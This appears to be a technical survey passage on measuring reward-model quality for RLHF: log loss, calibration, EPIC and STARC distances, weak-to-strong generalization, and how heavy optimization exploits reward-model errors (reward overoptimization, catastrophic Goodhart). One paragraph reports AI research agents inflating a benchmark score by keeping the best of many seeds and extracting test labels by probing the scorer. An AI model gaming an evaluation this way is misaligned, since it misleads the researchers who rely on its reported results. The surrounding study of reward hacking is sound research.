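Log loss, the loss used in Bradley–Terry training, depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while accuracy and rank correlation do not. Suppose 75% of labelers prefer response A to response B. One reward model's score gap corresponds to a 75% preference for A, and another's to 90%. Both score A higher, so they have the same accuracy. On fresh labels, the first has an average loss of 0.56 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), which is the lowest possible, and the second has a loss of 0.65.

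The excess log loss is the average loss minus this noise floor, so it is 0 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. It equals the KL divergence in the decomposition by Pukdee and colleagues, measured on test pairs instead of training pairs. To express the result as a share, the developer can measure how much each model improves on the loss of 0.69 from always predicting 50%. The best possible model improves on it by 0.13 nats and the second model by 0.04, or 29% as much. A model that predicted 95% would have a higher loss than one that always predicted 50%.

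In an experiment with a gold model and simulated noise, the researcher can calculate the floor exactly. With human labels, the developer needs many labels per pair, because a few would make the estimated floor too low and the excess too high. A developer comparing two reward models on the same labels doesn't need the floor, because it cancels out.

Calibration measures whether the predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. To calculate the expected calibration error, the developer sorts the test pairs into groups by score gap, converts the gaps into predicted probabilities, and averages the absolute difference between predicted and observed agreement in each group. Suppose a reward model predicts 60% agreement on half of the pairs and 90% on the rest, but the observed agreement is 58% and 78%. The differences are 2 and 12 points, so the calibration error is their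 average, 7 points.

Dividing every score by 1.7 would lower the predictions to 56% and 78% and cut the calibration error to about 1 point, without changing the model's ranking of any pair. Best-of-n would be unaffected, but in training with a KL penalty, the change would have the same effect as multiplying β by 1.7.

A reward model can have a low calibration error without distinguishing better responses from worse ones. For example, if the developer shuffles the two responses in each pair, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated. Good calibration also shows only that the model's predicted probabilities match how often labelers choose each response, and those choices include any bias the labelers share.

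### Reward distances

Two reward functions can give very different numbers and still lead to the same behavior. Reinforcement learning researchers have developed measures of distance between reward functions that ignore such differences. They usually study tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot, where each step has its own reward.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding a constant to the reward at every step in a task that never ends. Potential shaping doesn't change it either. For example, a robot might get 5 extra points for entering a room and lose 5 for leaving it. Over a long run, the bonuses and penalties cancel out. More generally, shaping gives every state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one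 step later. Over a whole run, the additions reduce to a term that depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't influence. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes all three changes as policy-preserving transformations.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which removes these differences in two stages. It first replaces the reward R for taking action a in state s and reaching s′ with

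R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for random actions and states. Raising the potential of s lowers R(s, a, s′), but it lowers the average reward from s by the same amount, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The other terms cancel the potential of s′ and any constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, which removes differences in scale, and converts it to a distance:

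EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

A typical language reward model gives one score to a whole response, so the first stage only subtracts each prompt's average score. If the random actions are responses from the policy, ρ is then the same correlation as in the accuracy formula. Under normality, a true accuracy of 75% gives an EPIC distance of 0.38, and 90% gives 0.16.

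EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, which helps when a gold model is used in place of human judgment. If a reward model's distance from the gold model is 0.3, and the gold model's distance from human judgment is 0.1, the reward model's distance from human judgment is at most 0.4. Its correlation with human judgment is then at least 1 − 2 × 0.4² = 0.68. Using this bound requires measuring the gold model's distance from human judgment.

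Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the true reward lost by optimizing the wrong reward. The limit is proportional to the distance times a factor K, which must be large enough that the optimized policies never make any step more than K times as often as it appears in the comparison data. If a policy learns to write a response that makes up one in a million of those in the data, K is about a million and the limit is useless. Broader data helps, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC then evaluates a learned reward on steps outside the reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate.

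Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and its distances take three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a standard version that removes potential shaping and any difference in how a reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, for example, rewards of 1 and 1 are equivalent to rewards of 2 and 0.
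2. Divide each standard version by its overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

EPIC doesn't remove the difference between rewards of 1 and 1 and rewards of 2 and 0, so it can separate two rewards that rank all policies identically. A STARC distance is zero if, and only if, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that whenever the reward model prefers one policy to another,

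true reward lost by switching to it ≤ U × (best possible − worst possible true reward) × distance

where U is a constant. They prove a matching lower limit as well, so if the distance is large, the reward model must approve of some switch that loses a lot of true reward.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimates were less reliable in a simulated robot-arm task. The distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it should be 0, but the estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The researchers attribute the error to sampling noise and note that the estimates still rank the rewards correctly.

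Both distances require access to the true reward, so developers can use them with gold models but not directly with people. STARC's guarantee also covers every possible policy, including one that writes gibberish. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary text but overrates gibberish could therefore have a large STARC distance, and a developer who sampled only ordinary text wouldn't notice.

### The share of performance recovered

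The most direct measure is how much better the policy gets. The researcher optimizes the starting policy twice with the same settings, once against the reward model and once against the true reward, usually a gold model. Then

share of performance recovered = gain in true reward from optimizing the reward model / gain in true reward from optimizing the true reward

Suppose the starting policy has an average true reward of 0.5. Optimizing against the gold model raises it to 2.5, a gain of 2.0, while optimizing against the reward model raises it to 1.8, a gain of 1.3. The share recovered is 1.3/2.0, or 65%. Wen and colleagues call the same ratio the "normalised drop ratio", although a higher value is better. The share is negative if optimization makes the policy worse.

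For best-of-n with normally distributed scores and rewards, the expected share of true reward recovered is ρ, the correlation between score and true reward. Selecting the response with the highest true reward raises the expected true reward by m standard deviations, where m depends on n. Selecting by score instead raises the expected score by m of its own standard deviations, so the expected true reward rises by ρm standard deviations. A share of 65% therefore corresponds to a true accuracy of about 72% and a ρ² of 0.42. If a researcher reports that a reward model "recovers 65%", the reader needs to know whether that is the share of the possible gain in reward (ρ) or the share of its variance explained (ρ²).

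In this simple case, the share doesn't depend on n. But more optimization can make a real reward model's errors worse, so researchers should always report the amount of optimization with the share.

Gleave and colleagues give two reasons not to judge a reward model only by the policy optimized on it. A good reward model can get a low share of true reward because the training algorithm failed, and a bad one can get a high share because its errors didn't matter in the test. For example, suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks A first and C above B. The policy still chooses A, but if A later becomes unavailable, it chooses C even though people prefer B.

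### Weak-to-strong generalization

Researchers use a similar ratio to study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a small language model. They trained it on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

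PGR = (accuracy of the student − accuracy of the weak supervisor) / (accuracy of the ceiling model − accuracy of the weak supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling model is the large model trained on correct ones. If the weak supervisor has 60% accuracy, the student 62% and the ceiling model 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10%.

For reward modeling, PGR compares accuracies, so it differs from the share of performance recovered. Burns and colleagues did not optimize any policy. A PGR of 100% also doesn't mean full recovery of the true reward, because the ceiling model makes mistakes. PGR needs no correction for a constant flip rate in the test labels, because such noise pulls all three accuracies toward 50% by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio.

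The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family and the human comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when they were not much larger than their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, by contrast, the largest students often recovered more than half.

One reason is that students learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. With unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly would copy the supervisor and have a PGR of zero. These errors resemble the biases that human labelers share. In the reward-modeling setup of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), for example, the response that the weak model scores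 higher is always labeled as chosen, so labeling the same pair again would give the same result.

Burns and colleagues raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the responses, without showing it which ones people preferred. Stopping training at the best moment brought PGR to 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

Later methods have done much better on some datasets. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trained models on labels they generated themselves, chosen to be consistent with one another. On one reward-modeling dataset, this matched training on the correct labels and beat training on crowdworkers' labels. The researchers also optimized an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 against a reward model trained this way, a step Burns and colleagues had not taken. On average, the assistant did as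 well as one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. A supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters was used to train a student with 4 billion to predict preferences between chat responses. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost of the agents' work at about $18,000.

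The agents could submit predictions to the scoring system as often as they liked, so the 0.97 may partly reflect selection on the test set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Some worked out correct test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. But the best method also worked on math and coding problems that the agents had not used to develop it, so the methods weren't just products of these tricks.

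When the researchers tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they had not found a good way to elicit the larger model's preferences. Even a PGR near 1 may therefore not carry over to other models and data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses the same supervisor, student and ceiling model to test how reward models perform when the preferences change.

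### Which measure answers which question

The last column lists what a developer or researcher needs in addition to the reward model's scores.

| Question | Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model pick the better response? | True accuracy | The true order, or noisy labels and an estimate of the noise |
| How much of the variation in true reward do the scores explain? | ρ² | Gold scores, or true accuracy on random pairs if rewards and scores are roughly normal |
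| Does the model rank several responses correctly? | Rank correlation | The true order of several responses per prompt |
| How far are the predicted choice probabilities from the real ones? | Excess log loss | Labels and the noise floor (no floor needed to compare two models) |
| Is the model overconfident or underconfident? | Calibration error | Labels for many pairs at each size of score gap |
| How much true reward could a policy lose by following the model? | EPIC or STARC distance | The true reward, and samples that cover what optimized policies may do |
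| How much of the possible improvement does the policy achieve? | Share of performance recovered | A gold model and two optimization runs |
| How much better is a student than its weak supervisor? | PGR | Test labels, the supervisor and a ceiling model |

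## Why optimization finds errors that accuracy misses

A reward model's errors do the least harm when they are normally distributed and unrelated to how good a response is. Best-of-n then achieves a share ρ of the possible gain in true reward. At 75% accuracy, ρ is 0.71, so best-of-n loses about 30% of the gain. With best-of-16, a perfect reward model would raise the average true reward by 1.77 standard deviations, while a model with 75% accuracy raises it by 1.25. At n = 1,000, the gains are 3.24 and 2.29.

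Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that if a reward model's errors are normally distributed and independent of a bounded true reward, a higher score always means a higher expected true reward, so more optimization never hurts. Other errors can make heavy optimization harmful while barely affecting accuracy.

### A flaw in one response out of 10,000

Suppose a reward model reproduces the true reward exactly, except on one response in 10,000. That response's true reward is ten standard deviations below average, but the reward model gives it the highest score. In the stained jumper example, the response might confidently tell the user to mix bleach with vinegar, which gives off poisonous gas.

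The model misorders a pair only if exactly one of the two responses is flawed, which happens in 2 × 0.0001 × 0.9999, or 0.02%, of pairs. Its true accuracy is therefore 99.98%. A test on 2,000 pairs contains 4,000 responses, and the chance that none of them is flawed is 0.9999^4000, or 67%, in which case the test would show no errors. Most of the remaining tests would contain only one misordered pair.

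Best-of-n returns the flawed response whenever it is among the n draws. For n = 1,000, this happens 9.5% of the time. Otherwise, the user gets the best of 1,000 ordinary responses, which is 3.24 standard deviations above average. The expected true reward is 0.905 × 3.24 − 0.095 × 10, or about 2.0.

| n | Chance of returning the flawed response | Expected true reward without the flaw | Expected true reward with the flaw |
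|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.9 | −4.9 |

The expected true reward peaks at about 2.5 near n = 250 and then falls, while the score keeps rising.

Training with a KL penalty also finds the flaw. Suppose the flawed response scores 6 and the other scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With β = 1, the best policy under the penalty produces the flawed response 2.4% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.7. With β = 0.5, the rate is 69% and the average is −6.3.

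Gui and colleagues prove that an error confined to the top fraction δ of scores changes the expected true reward of best-of-n by at most n × δ times the range of true rewards, so such a flaw has little effect when n is small enough. In this example, nearly all true rewards lie between −10 and 4, so at n = 100 the flaw can lower the expected true reward by at most about 0.14, and it actually lowers it by 0.12. A developer who tests best-of-100 and finds steady improvement has therefore learned little about best-of-10,000.

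### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy gives every pair the same weight, but best-of-n depends on the few responses with the highest scores. With n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, while only 2% of random pairs include a response from that group. Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it gives its top 1% of scores to responses picked at random. Its accuracy is still 99%, but best-of-64 raises the average true reward by 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for a perfect model. Best-of-1,000 does no better than a single random draw.

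Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of a mistake. If the one flawed response in 10,000 were one standard deviation below average instead of ten, best-of-10,000 would have an expected true reward of 0.8. If it were 100 below, the expected true reward would be −62. The true accuracy is 99.98% in all three cases, so testing more pairs would give a more precise estimate of accuracy but wouldn't distinguish between them.

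Developers also usually measure accuracy on responses from the starting policy, but optimization changes which responses appear. The flawed reward model misorders 0.02% of pairs from the starting policy and 47% of pairs of best-of-10,000 winners. Accuracy falls even when errors are harmless. A model with normally distributed errors and 75% accuracy on the starting policy's responses is only about 63% accurate on pairs of best-of-64 winners. Those winners all have high scores, so the differences between their scores are small compared with the errors.

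Selection also favors responses that the reward model overrates. If true reward and error each have a standard deviation of 1, as in the model with 75% accuracy, the winner of best-of-64 has an average score of 3.3, of which 1.66 is true reward and 1.66 is error, even though the model's error averages zero over all responses. This overrating does no harm as long as the overrated responses are also better than average.

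The damage starts when a response with a high error also has low quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses, whose scores are weighted 60% on true quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature.

| Response | Share of the starting policy's output | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
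| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model correctly orders 92% of pairs of different responses, and its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with quality. Best-of-4 raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84, but best-of-100 returns the worst response 87% of the time and lowers average quality to 0.47.

### Heavy-tailed errors

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when this happens to a reward model by writing its score as the true reward plus an error. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as their size increases. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential curve as t grows.

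Their main theorem applies when the scores of the starting policy's responses have a heavy tail and a finite mean. In that case, for any target score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy has an average score above the target and a KL divergence from the starting policy below the limit. The theorem doesn't assume that the error is independent of the true reward.

For example, suppose the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. A policy can then raise its average score by 10 if it produces extremely high-scoring responses slightly more often. The next table shows two ways to do this.

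| Extra responses score above | Share of output | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 150 | 0.098 | 10.7 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 0.0016 | 15.3 |

When scores have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score while hardly changing, by giving slightly more probability to rare responses with extreme scores. The more extreme those scores are, the smaller the KL divergence needed for the same increase. With a light tail, a given increase requires a minimum KL divergence above zero. If the chance of scoring above t were e^(−t), raising the average score by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

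A KL penalty doesn't guarantee that a higher score means a better policy. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with a tiny KL divergence has almost the same average true reward as the starting policy, however high its score. Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence both grow without limit, which could allow the true reward to grow as well. They consider failure likely if the developer caps the KL divergence or keeps adjusting β to hold it at a fixed value.

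Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose penalizing Rényi divergence instead, which gives more weight to responses whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the table, this divergence rises as the responses become more extreme. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the average score for tails that fall like e^(−t^θ) with any positive θ. Such tails are lighter than the one in the example but can still be heavy. The guarantee covers only the reward model's score, so a policy could stay within the limit while its true reward falls.

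Kwa and colleagues also consider a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only responses that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the remaining responses returns to the starting policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential curve and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

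When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score usually reflects a huge error on an ordinary response, whereas with light-tailed errors the response is usually good as well. Wealth is heavy-tailed and height is light-tailed, so if two people's combined wealth is enormous, one of them is probably very rich and the other ordinary, but if their combined height is extreme, both are probably tall. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that optimization stays useful if the true goal has a heavier tail than the error.

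For best-of-n with a bounded true reward and independent errors, Gui and colleagues prove three outcomes as n grows:

| Error | Average true reward of best-of-n |
|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches the highest possible |
| Laplace (exponential tail) | Levels off below the highest possible |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to the average of a single random draw |

They checked these results in simulations with n up to 512 and six levels of correlation between score and true reward. When the errors had very heavy tails (Student's t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom), the true reward rose and then fell at all six levels. A higher correlation only delayed and softened the fall. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at n = 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall. A more accurate reward model can therefore make more optimization safe, but not an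 unlimited amount.

### Errors that depend on quality

Errors independent of quality can eliminate the gains from optimization, but they can't push the true reward below the starting policy's average in the limit. Only errors related to quality, like those in the rare-flaw example, can do that.

Normally distributed errors can then be harmful too. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors vary most at one level of true reward, best-of-n eventually returns responses at that level. If they vary most for the worst responses, heavy optimization selects those responses. In one simulation where performance fell, the reward model still ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

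*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for roughly when this happens on questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers are both normal, right answers score higher on average, and wrong answers have a wider spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at about

n = exp(D² / (2S²))

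where D is the difference between the average scores and S is the difference between the standard deviations. Suppose right answers score 1 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the reward model prefers the right answer in 73% of pairs, and the turning point is around n = 3,000. If their standard deviation is 1.5, it does so in 71% of pairs, but the turning point is around n = 7. A difference of two points in accuracy could easily be chance in a small test, and here it accompanies a 400-fold difference in how far optimization can go.

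Selecting for high scores can fail to find the best responses even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a standard normal true reward, with normal errors (standard deviation 2) on responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1 and no errors on the rest. The average true reward of responses scoring above 2 is about 0.57. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers the average to about 0.32, because most high scores now come from mediocre responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average as 0 as the threshold rises, but it is 1, because responses near the top of the mediocre range need the smallest errors to pass a very high threshold. The average still never exceeds 1, though the starting policy sometimes produces much better responses.

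### How much a small pairwise error guarantees

Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error doesn't limit the loss in expected true reward if rewards can be arbitrarily large. Their proof uses a reward model that gives the same top score to, say, 1% of responses. One in a hundred of these is worthless, and the rest are excellent. The pairwise error is 0.01%, but an algorithm that picks uniformly at random from the top group gets a worthless response 1% of the time. If an excellent response has a true reward of a million, the expected loss is 10,000. This loss grows with the reward of the excellent responses, while the pairwise error stays the same.

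The loss in this example is only 1% of what a perfect choice would achieve. It can be much larger if the algorithm happens to favor the worthless responses, since the reward model's scores don't steer it away from them. The theorem applies to every algorithm that only samples responses and reads their scores, so a better selection rule can't remove the problem.

Win rate is easier to protect, because a lost comparison counts the same however bad the losing response is. Suppose optimization makes no response more than M times as probable as under the starting policy. Sriraman and Block prove that the win rate against the starting policy, measured by the true reward, is then within M × pairwise error of the win rate measured by the reward model. For best-of-n, M is n. The next table applies this bound to the reward model with one flawed response in 10,000, whose pairwise error is 0.02%.

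| n | Win rate according to the reward model | Guaranteed true win rate | Actual true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 97% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 80% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | none | 37% |

At n = 1,000, best-of-n still wins 90% of comparisons, although its expected true reward has already peaked. A developer who tracked only the win rate would see a small decline and might not realize that one answer in ten was dangerous.

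### Optimizing over a very large set of outcomes

An agent that acts in the world can reach far more outcomes than a model that answers questions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward a fixed reward model must contain before an agent can safely optimize it to the full. They give a lower limit:

bits of information ≥ d / attainability

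Attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the outcome with the highest attainability. The quantity d is the KL divergence between two coin tosses. The first coin's probability of heads is the lowest acceptable true reward, and the second's is slightly above the average true reward from optimizing an arbitrary reward function.

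If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, d is 2.3 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the reward model needs at least 2.3 million bits, because the agent might face any of about a million situations, each with different reachable outcomes, and the reward model has to identify an acceptable one in each.

Noise increases the number of labels needed. A preference label carries at most one bit, and with a constant flip rate of 25% it carries at most 0.19 bits. Getting 2.3 million bits from labels alone would therefore take at least 12 million labels. In practice, a reward model built on a pretrained language model already contains some information about what people want, which counts toward the 2.3 million bits.

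The theorem assumes that knowing the true reward of one outcome does not help predict the reward of any other. This is a strong assumption because a reward model is useful only if it can generalize. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes are sorted into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The limit then depends on the chance of reaching a group. If the agent could reach some group in every environment, the requirement would fall to 2.3 bits. The researchers argue that grouping would help little for a coding agent that manages an energy grid, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments. That is plausible for detailed histories of the grid but less so for broad groups such as "the power stays on and nobody tampers with the safety settings".

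They also prove that limited optimization can be useful. However little information a reward model is allowed to contain, some reward model within that limit, optimized by some amount, does better than acting with no information. This holds as long as policies that look equally good in advance can differ in practice. The theorem doesn't identify the right amount of optimization.

"Catastrophic" means something different here than in the work of Kwa and colleagues, where the true reward only returns to its starting level. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same three researchers, uses two reference points: the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent, and the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. An agent causes harm if it does worse than the first, and the harm is more catastrophic the closer the result comes to the second. A robot that knocks over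 a vase does harm, but the result stays very near the first reference point.

### When good average accuracy does protect

Light tails remove one of the dangers, and evidence suggests some real reward models have them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for texts that it would overrate. Using the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.4. A stronger search might have found worse examples. Errors can also depend on quality even when tails are light, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed.

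Average accuracy can also be a good warning sign. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on public sets of math, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following problems, with 32 answers to each problem. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and problem set, the top-scoring eighth of answers were right more often than average. The six exceptions were all on coding problems. In one, best-of-n peaked at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. In three others, best-of-n did worse than a random draw at every n above 1, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at n = 32. Pairwise accuracy was almost as good as a direct measure of the top scores at identifying the cases in which a smaller n would have helped. But we can't tell from 32 answers per problem what would happen at n = 1,000.

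Limiting optimization protects against rare flaws even if the developer can't find them. Sriraman and Block suggest drawing many responses and picking at random from the top fraction, instead of always returning the top response. If one response in 10,000 is flawed, picking from the top 1% gives an expected true reward of about 2.5, roughly the same as best-of-n at its peak. This reward doesn't fall as the number of draws increases, because selection makes no response more than 100 times as probable as it was.

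Policy-gradient training usually has no such limit. If training makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more probable, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as probable. The win-rate guarantee is then useless unless the pairwise error is well below 1 in 17,000. To show with 95% confidence that the error is even below 1 in 17,000, a developer would need to test the reward model on about 50,000 correctly labeled pairs and find no mistakes.

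The developer can get a useful guarantee from far fewer pairs if the test responses cover what the optimized policy writes. M is then calculated relative to the source of the test responses instead of the starting policy. If no response is more than twice as likely under the optimized policy as under that source, a pairwise error of 5% changes the win rate against the source by at most 10 percentage points.

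## What experiments found when policies were optimized

In principle, a reward model that orders 99.98% of pairs correctly can still ruin a policy. To test how well accuracy predicts results in practice, researchers optimize a policy against each of several reward models and check whether the more accurate models produced better policies.

### How closely accuracy and policy quality move together

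Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs from public datasets. All ten started from the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and differed only in how many training labels the researchers had flipped. The researchers then used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it, which gave 90 combinations of gold model and reward model.

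The researchers used best-of-1,280 sampling and, separately, PPO with no KL penalty to optimize a Llama 3 policy against each reward model. They measured the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and tested the policies on its 2,733 distinct prompts. The table shows how accuracy correlated with the share of performance recovered.

| Correlation | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
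| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Kendall's correlation is the easiest to interpret. If we pick two combinations at random, the one with the more accurate reward model gives the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% of the time with PPO.

To measure how well accuracy identifies the best single reward model to use, Wen and colleagues ranked the nine policies for each gold model and found the rank of the policy trained with the most accurate reward model. They then averaged one divided by that rank, which would give 1 if the most accurate reward model always produced the best policy. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 expected from choosing a reward model at random.

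Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different results. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n optimization became stronger. With a gold model trained on data with 15% of labels flipped, the score eventually declined for nearly every reward model. Most of the gold models were trained on data with flipped labels, so the experiment's "true reward" usually includes some deliberate error.

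The best evidence for accuracy comes from an experiment with human judges. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), and tested which of its 12 metrics predicted how people would rate the final policies. The starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each of nine public reward models selected its preferred response to each prompt.

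The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a separate copy of the policy on each reward model's choices. DPO makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones without sampling new responses during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies.

The researchers' LMArena blog post, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, reports that accuracy on 16,038 human preference pairs predicted these votes best. Accuracy on problems with checkable answers predicted them less well. The researchers also measured how closely each reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots matched people's ranking, but this had almost no correlation with the votes. The next table gives the published accuracies on hard prompts, which correlate at 0.71 with the policies' ratings.

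| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Rating of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
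| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |

Here too, reward models with similar accuracy led to policies with different ratings. InternLM2-7B and the Skywork model based on Llama differ by 0.3 points in accuracy, but their policies' ratings differ by 28 points, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. Four of the nine policies rated no higher than the original Llama model, which was rated 1178. The differences in quality were modest. The best and worst policies were 44 points apart, which on the usual scale for such ratings means the best would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons.

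Users of the same website supplied the test labels and the final ratings, so a reward model that reproduces their biases does well on both. A simple rule that always prefers the longer response reached 59.8% accuracy on the hard prompts, higher than three of the nine reward models. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations fell slightly for human preference pairs but not for problems with checkable answers. The experiment shows that accuracy predicts people's approval, which reflects any biases they share.

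### Which test pairs predict best

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on responses from the policy that the developer plans to optimize. With that policy's responses, the Spearman correlation for best-of-n was 0.64, lower than the 0.75 they had found with RewardBench's original responses. For PPO it was 0.65, slightly higher than the original 0.61.

The quality of the responses mattered more. Wen and colleagues sorted responses to each prompt by gold score and drew the better and worse response of each pair from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted results best when measured on pairs of a middling and a poor response. For PPO, it predicted results best when measured on pairs of a very good and a middling response. They suggest that PPO optimizes harder, so the reward model has to order the best responses correctly. This may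 not be the whole explanation, because best-of-1,280 also selects from near the top of the ranking.

The choice of prompts also matters. For best-of-n on math prompts, accuracy on math had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other subjects. With PPO, accuracy on math was the worst predictor of results on math, with a correlation of 0.15. PPO changes one set of parameters for all prompts, so training on one subject can affect the others. Rewording the test prompts had little effect on the correlation for best-of-n but steadily weakened it for PPO.

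Testing on more responses per prompt also improves the prediction. Five responses form ten pairs, which is four times as many pairs per response as two responses give. Using five raised the correlation with accuracy from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Rank correlations and the best-of-5 measure described earlier did about as well as accuracy. Calibration error predicted very little, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

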